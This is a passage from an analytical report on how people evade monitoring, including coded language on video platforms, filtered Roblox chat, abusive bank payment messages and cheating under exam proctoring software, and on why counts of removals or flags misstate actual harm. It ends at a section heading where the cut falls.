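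The researchers labelled 1,755 such videos by hand. In 11.05% of them, the creators hid the harmful meaning behind irony, a euphemism or a positive description, such as a cosmetic-sounding name for self-harm. In 23.36%, they diluted it with irrelevant slogans, emojis or visual effects. If no video used both tactics, about a third of the sample was disguised.

The 11.05% figure is a minimum for this sample, since the annotators could count only the codes they recognised. It may not hold for harmful videos in general. The team found many of the sampled videos by starting with a few examples and following recurring keywords, which could make some kinds of wording more common in the sample than on the platforms.

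Disguising harmful videos appears to help them avoid removal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that the platforms often removed openly harmful videos within a month, while disguised ones were significantly more likely to stay online. Overall, though, about 96% of the harmful videos found on Kwai in December 2025 were still online at least a month later, as were 83% of those on Douyin.

These survival rates are too high for disguise to be the main reason. If a third of the videos were disguised, as in the hand-labelled sample, and all of these survived, then about 94% of the undisguised videos on Kwai and 75% of those on Douyin must also have survived. Most of the problem would be ordinary detection error or slow enforcement, which the platforms could reduce without decoding disguised videos.

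A national crackdown in September 2025 had a larger visible effect. Between July and October, the share of recommended videos that were potentially harmful fell from 14.6% to 2.9% on one simulated account and from 12.9% to 3.1% on another. Both rates were still below 4% in December. The researchers measured this with their own classifier, so the result does not depend on how many videos the platforms removed. But they had no comparison group unaffected by the crackdown, and any new disguises that their classifier missed would also have looked like a fall in harm.

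### The educator who writes "seggs"

Coded language counts as disguise, in the sense of harm displacement, only if the content behind it is harmful. A health educator who writes "seggs" for "sex" in a video about contraception is trying to get past a monitor, just like someone who uses a euphemism for self-harm. But her video would be harmless in either spelling, so she has displaced no harm.

| Post | Plain wording | Coded wording that works |
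|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The monitor records an incident | The harm remains but goes unrecorded |
| Harmless | The monitor may raise a false alarm | The false alarm disappears, and no harm has moved |

Coded language can also distort raw removal figures when people use it for harmless posts. For example, a platform might remove 1,000 posts a month, of which 600 are harmful and 400 are educational. If all the educators start using a code that evades moderation, removals fall by 40%. Recorded incidents, which exclude false alarms, stay at 600, and actual harm does not change. The platform might wrongly report the fall as progress, while an observer who noticed the 400 newly coded posts might wrongly report displaced harm.

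A rough calculation from the two Chinese studies suggests that counting coded posts could be a misleading way to measure harm. Zhou, Sun and colleagues classed 6.1% of recommended videos as potentially harmful, and about 11% of their hand-labelled harmful videos used euphemism or a similar disguise. If harmless videos used coded words as often as Zhao's film recaps did, at about 15%, only about one coded video in 22 would be harmful. Film recaps probably contain more codes than most videos, but even if the rate for harmless videos were a tenth as high, about two-thirds of coded videos would still be harmless. These numbers are only illustrative because the studies cover different kinds of videos and codes.

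Codes also burden harmless speakers. Several creators interviewed by Klug and colleagues were frustrated at having to use codes, including some who said their audiences found them funny. One felt that dodging the filter took time away from making helpful videos. Calhoun told Yates that people of all backgrounds alter their words on TikTok, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression mainly belonged to marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no data showing how well this fear matches its removals.

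Reclaimed slurs make moderation harder because members of the targeted group use them to express pride or solidarity, while others still use them as abuse. A filter that detects the word but not its context will treat both uses alike. A queer creator told Klug and colleagues that TikTok always took down posts containing one such word as hate speech, so the creator switched to a coded version.

Asking members of the group to decide does not fully solve this, because they often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur that their community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement among annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

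Scores from Perspective API, an automated tool for rating toxic language, matched the annotators' judgements poorly. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the judgements annotators made when asked to assume that the author was an outsider. This suggests that the tool is especially likely to misjudge what members of the group write.

The sample was small and came from networks of people who work on AI, so other members of these communities might disagree more or less than the participants did. Still, the disagreement makes harm harder to measure. If members of a community cannot agree on whether a post is hateful, an estimate of H will depend on whose judgement the researcher uses.

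### Behaviour after a removal

Removing a post may teach its author to follow the rule or to get around it. A platform could measure the effect by randomly leaving some rule-breaking posts up, then comparing the later behaviour of users whose posts were removed with that of users whose posts stayed up. The largest recent study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), instead uses observational data on ordinary removals. It analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025.

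They estimated the probability of three responses. A user probably self-censored if their posting fell unusually sharply after the removal, and probably resisted if moderators kept removing a large share of what they posted. The probability of compliance is what remains:

Compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

After a removal, most users stayed and did not keep getting caught. Average compliance was 0.878 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.765 after removals for harmful or illegal content, which also had the highest scores for self-censorship (0.145) and resistance (0.097).

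But someone who repeats the harmful act in language that moderators do not recognise also counts as compliant, because they neither leave nor get caught. Zhou, Young and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty in earlier research, where users who kept posting after an explanation might have accepted the rule or learned to get around it. Their own score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it relies on later removals. In terms of the identity R = H × s × d, the score counts a fall in d as a fall in H.

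The dataset's size is also a little misleading, because only about 131,000 of the events, or 1.1%, concerned harmful or illegal content. About half concerned account problems, such as an account being too new or having too low a reputation score.

Compliance was higher when a bot announced the removal than when a human moderator or a shared moderator account did. The researchers suggest that people take an automated decision less personally. Another possibility is that bots apply simpler rules, which are easier to follow and to evade. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the later posts, including those that no moderator removed. The sample would still miss users who continued on another site, which is a particular concern when a platform bans a whole community.

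### How well language models read codes

Older filters match words against a list, so a new spelling can defeat them. Language models can often infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, helped Zhao build a dictionary of 2,067 terms after being fine-tuned on 20 additional examples. People still had to check its output, partly because some codes are ambiguous. One altered form could mean either "kill a person" or "dead person".

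Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested several models on the harmful videos in their dataset. With detailed instructions but no additional training, GPT-4 Turbo identified 17% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 identified 31%. Qwen-VL-Max, which also received 128 labelled examples, identified 76%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on their labelled videos identified 92% and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones.

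These figures cover all the harmful videos, most of which contained no euphemism, so they do not measure how well the models interpret coded language. The general models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Part of the gap is probably because training teaches a model where the annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless, as well as what the local expressions mean.

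A model that can decode "seggs" does not necessarily make better decisions about posts that use it. If the platform treats every mention of sex as suspicious, the health educator will face the same wrongful removals as before and will have a reason to find another code. The platform has to judge how the poster is using the word. This is harder than decoding it, as the disagreement over reclaimed slurs shows, and a language model has very little evidence when the post contains no text clues.

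## Harassment and grooming that chat filters miss

Coded harassment is abuse that its target recognises but an automated filter does not. It may use the same respellings as algospeak, or only ordinary words. AAP, an Australian news agency, gives the example of a message complimenting a woman on the jumper she wore at a train station that morning. If it comes from a violent former partner, she learns from it that he is watching her. A list of banned words cannot distinguish this message from a friendly one, because the threat depends on the history between the two people.

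Grooming, in which someone wins a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually, is hard to detect because the offender may not clearly break a platform's rules until the last step. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes an offender who picks out a child, builds trust, isolates the child from family and friends, and only then asks for something sexual. Platforms usually judge messages one at a time. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) objects to this because harm is "usually a process, not an event".

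The former partner who mentions the jumper may never have thought about a filter, so the filter may have missed the message through ordinary detection error. To show that people are disguising their messages, researchers need evidence that they changed what they wrote because of the monitor.

### Blocked messages on Roblox

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Roblox, an online platform where people, many of them children, play games made by other users. Its software checks chat messages before they appear and replaces whatever it blocks with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied what remained visible. They joined public servers for four popular games, each with settings for ages 9+ and 13+, and recorded 336 hours of the chat window. Text-recognition software turned the video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214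 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages (4.3%).

The researchers divided the chat into conversations of 50 lines and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort them by how safe they were for minors. They ran the model on their own computers to avoid uploading children's messages to another company. They report that it identified 7,254 unsafe conversations, but this total comes from a table that can count one conversation under several headings. Elsewhere they report that the model classified 5,208 conversations as "absolutely unsafe".

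They then read 440 of the flagged conversations and judged 322 of them (73%) to be unsafe. The five largest categories were:

| Category | Flagged | Read | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 80 | 54 (68%) |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 80 | 39 (49%) |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 60 | 49 (82%) |

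The model was wrong most often about sexual content and grooming, where a phrase can be innocent or alarming depending on what surrounds it.

These counts don't estimate how common unsafe chat is. To test the model, two annotators labelled 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. Of the 1,967 in English, they considered 287 unsafe, or about 15%. The model found about 205 of those 287 (71% recall), but more than two-thirds of the conversations it flagged were safe (31% precision). These two rates don't apply to the 5,208 conversations in the strictest class, because for this test the researchers counted a conversation as flagged unless the model called it "absolutely safe".

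Kaushik and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the model missed more than a quarter of unsafe conversations, but its false alarms raised the count by more than those misses lowered it. Under the broad definition, the model flagged about 12,000 conversations in the full dataset. Multiplying that count by the model's precision and dividing by its recall gives a little over 5,000, so the raw count is more than twice the corrected estimate.

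The 15% in the hand-labelled sample is a better guide, but it applies only to these four games and a broad definition of "unsafe". The model's instructions, for example, classed mild swearing and talk about being gay or lesbian as "absolutely unsafe". If the annotators used a similar standard, many of their 287 conversations may have involved little or no harm.

The evidence of adaptation comes from a separate reading of 12,612 messages, in which the researchers looked at what 94 users wrote after the filter had masked their messages at least seven times. Users spread a blocked message over several lines, reworded or respelled it, or tried variants until one got through. Some wanted to insult another player, while others wanted to exchange personal details or name another app, which can be a first step towards relocation.

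This is better evidence of disguise than a count of odd spellings, because the new version often appears within a few lines of the blocked one. The filter may help people adapt, since the hash marks show them immediately which words it blocked.

Still, the study cannot show whether the filter reduced harm overall. The 94 users were less than 0.1% of the total, and anyone who gave up after one blocked message could not have been selected. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 abusive messages and the senders get 200 of them through in another form. A researcher who reads the chats of persistent offenders will find plenty of evasion, even though 800 messages never reached anyone. Researchers would need to know how often people abandon a blocked message, and how much abuse there would be without the filter, to measure the net effect.

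Kaushik and colleagues also predict that users will respond to any improvement in moderation with new tactics. That is plausible, but they did not observe the filter before and after a change. They recommend judging whole conversations. Because checking every conversation this way would need too much computing power, they suggest giving closer scrutiny to users whose messages the filter often masks.

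### Abuse in bank payment descriptions

Some abusers send messages through channels not designed for conversation. In 2020, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest retail bank, discovered that people were making tiny payments to send abuse in the description field. Finextra, a financial news site, reports that more than 8,000 customers had received several deposits with potentially abusive messages, often of less than a dollar. According to Australian Associated Press, they received these deposits within three months. After losing every other way to reach a woman, one man sent her a few hundred messages through payments totaling about $2.38.

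At least some senders of abusive payment messages had relocated from other platforms. iTnews' *CBA to pilot transaction abuse referrals to NSW police* quotes a data scientist at the bank, who said senders used payments because they "are blocked on all the other platforms". After the bank began to block payments containing offensive words in June 2020, some senders disguised the words by respelling them or replacing letters with symbols.

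In 2021 the bank added a machine-learning model to detect patterns that the word filter missed. iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging* reports that the bank's deputy chief executive told a parliamentary committee it had found 229 "potentially serious" cases. The website Future Women describes the model as a "relationship-based model" that considers a payment description in context. A bank is well placed to do this because it can see earlier payments between the same two people.

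The bank's published figures do not show whether abuse has fallen. Commonwealth Bank (2021) reported more than 100,000 blocked payments between May and July 2021. In August 2023, the bank gave a rate of close to 400,000 a year (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). At that rate, the total since June 2020 would have passed 1.3 million by November 2023, but the bank reported nearly 1 million that month (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) gives a total of more than 1 million. Blocks may have become rare after 2023, or the bank may have kept using a round number.

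The bank's figures for serious cases are also hard to compare, because one perpetrator can make many transactions. In 2023 the bank said its model detected about 1,500 perpetrators a year, while in 2026 it said the system flagged about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year.

Even a consistent series of blocked payments would be hard to interpret. A sender who has three wordings blocked before a fourth gets through adds three blocks to the count and still delivers the message. Counts may also rise and fall with the number of payments. NAB, another large Australian bank, recorded its highest-ever weekly count of abusive transactions just before Christmas 2024 (NAB, 2025). Abuse may well increase then, but people probably also send each other more payments.

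Blocking may still reduce harm more in this setting than it usually does online. Unlike a fraudster, who can look for another victim, an abusive former partner wants to reach one particular person, and she has a limited number of accounts and devices. If payments really are his last channel, he has no other way to reach her online. The bank also disconnects victims' accounts from PayID, a service that lets people send money to a phone number or email address. This makes the channel harder to use, whatever the abuser writes. The bank's figures don't measure whether he then gives up or starts waiting outside her home.

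### Company names in place of slurs

People can also adapt to a monitor before it is in use. In September 2016, Google announced machine-learning technology to counter online trolling, and Twitter was taking similar steps. On 22 September, a thread on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" forum called on users to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the forum, says this "Operation Google" was meant to poison the new systems. Filters would miss the coded abuse unless they learned the codes, and then they might flag ordinary mentions of the companies.

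Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected tweets containing six of the code words over about a month. They found that many people who used the code for Jewish people also used a typographic mark that singles out Jewish individuals, often to bully them. A filter that looks for slurs will miss this abuse, though people who know the mark will recognise it.

The researchers labelled 1,999 tweets by hand and trained a simple classifier on them. It caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets (83%) and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones (25%). They had deliberately balanced the sample between hateful and harmless tweets, but most people who name a company on Twitter presumably mean the company. If one in 100 tweets naming a company were hateful, only about 3% of the tweets the classifier flagged would be hateful. A current language model should do much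 better.

Operation Google seems to have had less effect on Twitter than the press coverage suggested, according to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*. The paper used a 1% sample of public tweets up to 5 October, so it could have missed later growth. The new words did become part of the forum's own vocabulary. Magu and colleagues later checked the accounts that used the codes most and found no new codes, although they expected new codes to emerge only slowly. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) describes a faster cycle, in which fixed glossaries soon go out of date. It proposes software that suggests possible new codes for human monitors to check.

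### Evidence that moderation reduces abuse in games

Game companies report large falls in abuse under automated moderation. Activision uses software to monitor voice and text chat in its Call of Duty series of shooting games. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) says that players' exposure to disruptive voice chat had fallen by 43% since January 2024, and the number of repeat voice offenders by 67% since a change in enforcement that June. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) says that repeat offence rates in two games had dropped by 43% and 38% since December 2024.

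Neither report explains how the company measured these changes, so disguise could account for some of them.

Player complaints are a useful check on chat filters because the target of a coded insult can report it even when software misses it. Roblox's head of voice safety told PC Gamer that abuse reports per hour of talk had halved after about a year of automated voice moderation. Roblox also tested warnings and timeouts during play. According to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*, filtered messages fell by 5% and abuse reports by 6% in some conditions. Players disguising their messages could explain the fall in filtered messages, but is less likely to explain the fall in reports.

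Player reports are also incomplete. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) found that many players whose chat its software flagged as toxic had never been reported by other players. A fall in reports can also mean that players have stopped bothering to complain.

*Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers from Caltech and Activision, used reports against players to measure the effect of penalties in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II. It compared players penalised on the day of a complaint with players penalised at least a week later, using the second group to see how people behave while unpunished. Prompt penalties reduced later reports per match by 70% for cheating, 46% for offensive usernames and 31% for offensive text chat. Stricter penalties worked no better than milder ones overall.

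Some of this reduction may not mean that players reformed. Moderators renamed players who had offensive usernames and could mute people in voice chat, and the penalty for cheating usually accompanied a ban. A muted player attracts no complaints about what he says, even if he has not reformed. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Li and colleagues adjusted for measures of play such as score and accuracy, but not for the seriousness of the offence, which could have affected how quickly moderators acted. Because human moderators confirmed the offences, the results are more about penalties than automated detection.

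Penalised players also took part less, with a 12% drop among those penalised for voice chat. Li and colleagues suggest that moderation drives away some people who don't want to change. Those people may have stopped being abusive or continued in another game.

Roblox has better evidence on repeat offending, from two field experiments with nearly 800,000 users in total. *In Suspense About Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports both experiments. The first compared one-hour and one-day suspensions for a first violation, and the second compared one-day and three-day suspensions for a second violation. All three researchers worked for Roblox, Gleason while he was a doctoral student at Northeastern University.

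Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* reports that longer suspensions reduced reoffending by 13% among first-time violators but only 4% among frequent ones. This fits the view from criminology that casual offenders are easier to deter than committed ones. Complaints from other users also fell, and time on the platform fell by at most 2%, so the whole effect probably wasn't due to violators disguising their behavior or leaving Roblox. The effect lasted at least three weeks and then faded. Every group in the experiments received a suspension, so the results show the benefit of a longer penalty rather than of moderation as a whole.

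Removing abuse may also prevent more of it. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, analysed data from another Call of Duty game and found that exposure to toxic behaviour made players more likely to behave toxically themselves in the same match. If so, a filter that blocks an insult may also prevent abusive replies. This diffusion of benefits would not appear in a count of blocked messages.

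Evidence on grooming is more mixed. Takano and colleagues ran a randomised trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app developed by Takano's employer, CyberAgent. Their model predicted risk mainly from who contacted whom and how often, rather than from the words in messages. This avoids some of the problems of coded language, and Japan's constitutional protection of private communications strictly limits the use of message content anyway. The app sent high-risk users a notice saying their behaviour resembled that of people who had run into trouble and reminding them not to share contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves.

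The trial compared 12,842 high-risk users who received notices with 12,844 in a control group. Among women, recorded violations related to grooming were 22% lower in the first two weeks and still 14% lower in the third month. Among men, there was no significant difference in any period. Takano and colleagues believe that most sexual predators are men, so the notices may have protected potential victims more than they deterred offenders. A child who sends a photograph under pressure counts as a violator in these data, so the drop among women may partly mean that fewer girls gave in to that pressure.

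The platform's own moderators recorded the violations, and the researchers acknowledge that some offenders evade the moderators. Users who learned from the notice that someone was watching could have become more careful about their wording. However, more careful wording would not explain why women who received the notice also used chat less at night, when most violations on the app occur.

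## Cheating outside the view of exam monitoring software

Unlike a chat filter, which receives every message even if it misjudges some, exam proctoring software receives only what a webcam, a microphone and the student's computer pick up. A student can cheat without leaving a trace in any of these. For example, she can read from notes below the camera's view, just as she would have without a camera. This is concealment, which lowers the detection probability (d) but not actual harm (H).

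### How a recording becomes a finding

*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) describes two main elements of proctoring software. The software films the student through the webcam, and it either blocks other uses of the computer, such as searching the web (known as locking down the browser), or records the screen. Some systems also make students show the room to the camera before they start.

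A person usually decides whether a recording shows cheating. In one system that Alessio and colleagues studied, two trained proctors reviewed every recording and marked likely violations, which the instructor could then confirm or dismiss. Proctorio, a widely used system, automates more of the work. It combines sound, video and keystrokes into a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and by default treats 60 or more as high. Teachers can choose which behaviours count towards the score, even after the exam, so the number of flags depends partly on their settings.

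A cheating student is counted in the misconduct figures only if the software flags her behaviour, a reviewer finds it suspicious and the university upholds the case. If the software flags half of all cheating, and the reviewer and university together confirm 40% of those cases, the figures include 20% of cheating (d = 0.2).

### An experiment with instructed cheaters

To measure d, researchers need to know who cheated. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) therefore chose which students would cheat. They paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to sit a mock exam on a first-year course they had already taken. They asked six to cheat without getting caught and five to act nervously but answer honestly, to test whether restlessness set off false alarms. The other 19 took the exam normally.

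The cheaters chose their own methods and could discuss them with one another. The researchers asked them to focus on technical methods, because an earlier informal test had shown that Proctorio could almost never detect traditional ones such as cheat sheets. Proctorio runs inside the web browser, and most of the cheaters got help through parts of the computer it did not monitor. One used paper notes and a phone.

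Proctorio flagged none of the 30 students as suspicious, although six of them were cheating. An honest student had the highest suspicion score, 51, and the highest score among the cheaters was 48. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheater, who had trouble with the software locking her out of the exam, and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

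The staff were not a fully independent check on the software, because they used its scores to decide how much of each recording to watch. They also found watching whole recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the highlights.

Bergmans and colleagues, who knew which students had cheated, then adjusted Proctorio's settings for each of the six cheaters. For three of them, no combination of settings put the student among the top 20% of suspicion scores. Better software might find more in the same recordings, and developers can retrain a monitor to recognise a disguise. But software cannot find a phone that no camera filmed, so detecting concealed cheating may require another sensor.

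The estimates of d are very imprecise because there were only six cheaters. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 46% for the software and from 0.4 to 64% for the reviewers. The cheaters were also more technically skilled than most students, had permission to cheat and could share ideas. They had no grade at stake, which may have kept them calmer than real cheaters. Detection could well be better in an ordinary class, though the informal test with cheat sheets suggests that students don't need much skill to cheat unnoticed.

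False suspicions matter more when few students cheat. If 30 students in a class of 300 cheated and the reviewers performed as they did at Twente, they would catch five cheaters and wrongly suspect about 11 honest students.

### Deterrence without detection

Most students at Twente still thought that Proctorio would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare Proctorio to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. Monitoring can deter a student who expects to get caught, even if the software would have missed her. H then falls even though d is close to zero.

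The comparison slightly understates what the software can detect, because none of the six cheaters tried anything as crude as working openly with a friend beside them, which a webcam would probably have caught. Proctoring may prevent casual cheating because it can detect it, and may prevent some other cheating because students wrongly believe it would be detected. The experiment measured only detection, so evidence for deterrence has to come from elsewhere.

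Other students also tend to think proctoring works. Woldeab and Brothen (2024) surveyed students in a large online US course who took their exams under Proctorio. The 321 who completed every survey gave an average rating of 3.48 out of 5 to a statement that proctoring reduces cheating and makes their results more legitimate to employers or graduate schools. This is mild agreement, and students might judge the two claims differently. *Responding to the COVID-19 emergency*, a study of three Australian universities, cites earlier research in which some students were less inclined to cheat online because they were more afraid of detection.

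This kind of deterrence depends on students not knowing the monitor's limits, much as the diffusion of benefits in Jersey City depended on people not knowing them, so it should weaken as students learn what the camera misses. Bergmans and colleagues point out that some students may also treat the software as a challenge.

### Lower scores under proctoring

If proctoring deters cheating, scores should fall when a university introduces it. Alessio and colleagues compared the scores of 147 students taking an online course in medical terminology at Miami University in Ohio. The course had nine sections, four of which used video proctoring for at least one test. After adjusting for test difficulty and length, they found that scores were 17 percentage points lower on proctored tests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 20. Students also used 20% of the allotted time on proctored tests,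 compared with 41% on unproctored ones.

The proctored students' shorter time is consistent with unproctored students looking things up. But the study did not measure cheating, and a nervous student might also rush to get away from the camera. Instructors also chose which sections had proctoring, rather than assigning it at random.

One section used a locked-down browser without a camera for two tests, and its scores were 7.5 points higher than those for unproctored tests. Students may have looked up answers on another device or in their notes, which the browser could not detect. But this was a single section of 20 students, so the difference could also have come from the instructor.

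Bergmans and colleagues summarise several similar comparisons. Dendir and Maxwell looked at two courses before and after webcam proctoring began. Hylton and colleagues compared proctored and unproctored groups. Vazquez and colleagues studied online students with a web-based proctor and classroom students with a live one.

| Study | Type of proctoring | Advantage of unproctored students |
|---|---|---|
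| Alessio and colleagues | Webcam | 17 points |
| Dendir and Maxwell | Webcam | 10 to 20% |
| Hylton and colleagues | Webcam | 3% |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Web-based proctor | 5% and 0.8% on two exams |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Live proctor in the room | 11 to 15% on three exams |

Hylton and colleagues attribute the small difference they found to anxiety rather than cheating. Students in Woldeab and Brothen's survey gave an average of 3.57 out of 5 when asked whether Proctorio made them anxious. Woldeab and Brothen argue from their earlier research that this anxiety need not harm performance much, and that a student's general tendency to be anxious matters more. They had no unproctored group to test this.

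Comparing two supervised groups helps separate the explanations, because cheating is less likely to cause a difference between them. Bergmans and colleagues also describe a study by Weiner and Hurtz of more than 14,000 people, in which scores overlapped heavily between online and on-site proctoring. For two semesters at the University of Minnesota, students with online proctoring scored 8% lower than those in a supervised room, but the gap disappeared in the third. Anxiety or unfamiliar technology could explain a gap of that size.

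Anxiety about webcams therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole 17-point difference at Miami University, and less cheating probably explains much of it. But if students under online proctoring still cheated without detection, the cheating could have raised their scores and hidden an effect of anxiety. The gap in Minnesota could likewise have disappeared because students became calmer or because they learned what the proctors missed.

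The results from Vazquez and colleagues are consistent with online proctoring preventing less cheating than a proctor in the room. They offer another explanation, which is that classroom students gained more from being unproctored because they had more opportunity to collaborate.

Some students also leave rather than submit to monitoring. At Miami University, 15 of the 80 students in proctored sections dropped the course, compared with seven of the 100 in the other sections. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, summarised by Bergmans and colleagues, 30% of participants withdrew from a proctored test and 19% from an unproctored one. Nobody knows how many left because they had planned to cheat, because they disliked the camera or for other reasons. Their absence makes comparisons of the remaining students' scores less reliable.

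Unproctored exams may still show which students know more. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) analysed nearly 2,000 students who took both supervised exams in person and unproctored ones online in spring 2020. Their scores in the two settings were highly correlated. But a correlation measures whether the same students do well in both settings, so it would not change if cheating added ten points to everyone's online score. The data also predate chatbots that could answer most exam questions.

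### What students admit

Surveys avoid the problem of interpreting scores, but they depend on people admitting to misconduct. Times Higher Education describes a review of 19 surveys with more than 4,600 participants. In surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic, 54.7% of participants admitted cheating in online exams, compared with 29.9% in earlier surveys. Phil Newton of Swansea University, who led the review, thinks the true rate was probably higher.

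The rise may be partly due to comparing different groups of students who answered different questions. These percentages also count people who cheated, perhaps only once, rather than exams in which someone cheated, so a university cannot compare them directly with the share of exams that its software flags.

Alessio and colleagues describe a study in which Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues observed cheating more directly. They planted a fake resource that came up when someone searched for the exact wording of a question, and compared students' answers with one another and with text on the web. They found that between 26% and 34% of students on a large open online course in India had looked up answers. The course was more anonymous than a university class, which may have encouraged cheating.

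### AI help and the return to test centres

AI has made a brief lapse in supervision much more useful to a cheat. A student with a hidden textbook still has to find the right page and understand it, whereas a chatbot can supply a finished answer. One accountancy student told the Financial Times about a friend who had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. Remote job interviews have a similar blind spot because the interviewer cannot see what else is on the candidate's screen.

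A case at Brown University in the United States suggests how much cheating can increase when an exam is unsupervised. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Roberto Serrano changed the format of his midterm out of concern for his students after a mass shooting at the university. The Decoder reports that they took it at home and averaged 96%, compared with the usual 65 to 80%. Many used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT. Serrano then held a supervised final in person, and the average fell to 48.6%, the lowest in the course's history.

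The 47-point fall is an imprecise measure of cheating. The two exams had different questions, and of the 86 students, 18 dropped the course and nine did not sit the final. The final average was also far below the usual range, perhaps because students who had relied on AI had learned less, or because the exam was harder. Still, the midterm average was so close to full marks that the exam could hardly have ranked students by ability.

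Some testing bodies have concluded that monitoring software can no longer keep up with cheating. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, stopped selling most remote exams in November 2025. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries where it has none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concerns about security "as technology evolves". City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than safeguards were, and that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

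PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that some ACCA students planned to watch for a fall in the March 2026 pass rates. There was no general fall. Between ACCA (2025) and ACCA (2026), pass rates rose on four papers, fell on five and stayed the same on two. The average across the 11 papers was 47% in both years.

This does not show that remote candidates had been honest. The vast majority of students already used test centres, so even widespread cheating among the rest would have had little effect on the overall pass rate. Suppose one candidate in ten had sat the exam remotely and cheating had raised this group's pass rate by 20 points. Ending the cheating would lower the overall rate by two points, while the rates for individual papers moved by as much as four. Comparing the pass rates of remote and in-centre candidates before the change would be more informative.

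The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT law school admission test, suspended online testing in mainland China after October 2025 and moved almost all candidates to test centres from August 2026. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blames the suspension on increasingly aggressive businesses that claim to offer cheating services for almost every standardised test. Of the 26,559 people who took the LSAT in August 2025, 39% did so remotely, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*.

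Krinsky writes in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote candidates make up about 40% of test takers but account for most score holds, in which the Law School Admission Council delays a result for security reasons. Remote candidates were therefore at least 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as candidates in test centres. They may have cheated more, or remote testing may have produced more ambiguous evidence.

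Test centres make cheating harder to conceal because staff control the room and the computer, but Krinsky says they are "not a panacea". Test centres also burden honest candidates. One ACCA student told PQ Magazine of a 280-mile round trip to sit an exam. The council exempts LSAT candidates from attending if they can show that they live more than 180 miles from a centre, and also exempts some who need medical accommodations.

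### What a flag rate can show

A university would see a low flag rate if proctoring had deterred nearly everyone, but also if most students were cheating out of view. If it confirms 10 cases of cheating in 1,000 proctored exams, and its reviewers catch one cheat in six, as in the Twente experiment, the true number is about 60. But that experiment's confidence interval means the true number could be anywhere from 16 to all 1,000.

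A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret if d is changing too. If AI doubled the number of cheats from 60 to 120 and reduced the chance of catching each one from one in six to one in 24, confirmed cases would fall from 10 to five. The same problem applies to school exams, even without remote proctoring. *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*, a UK government release, reports 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice in summer 2025, down 2.5% from 5,155 a year earlier. We cannot tell from those figures alone whether fewer students cheated or a smaller share of cheats were caught.

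Some ways of flagging students can hide a change in behaviour. Eindhoven University of Technology recommends that staff review the top 20% of suspicion scores, so the share of students reviewed stays the same however many cheat. Proctorio identifies some abnormalities by comparing each student with the group average, so a method of cheating stands out less as more students adopt it.

Confirmed cases establish a minimum for the amount of cheating, provided that the reviewers were right. A university could also ask a random sample of students to answer similar questions in a supervised room. If flags had fallen but the gap between remote and supervised scores had widened, it would be more likely that students were hiding their cheating than that they were cheating less.

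## Moving to platforms and tools with fewer checks

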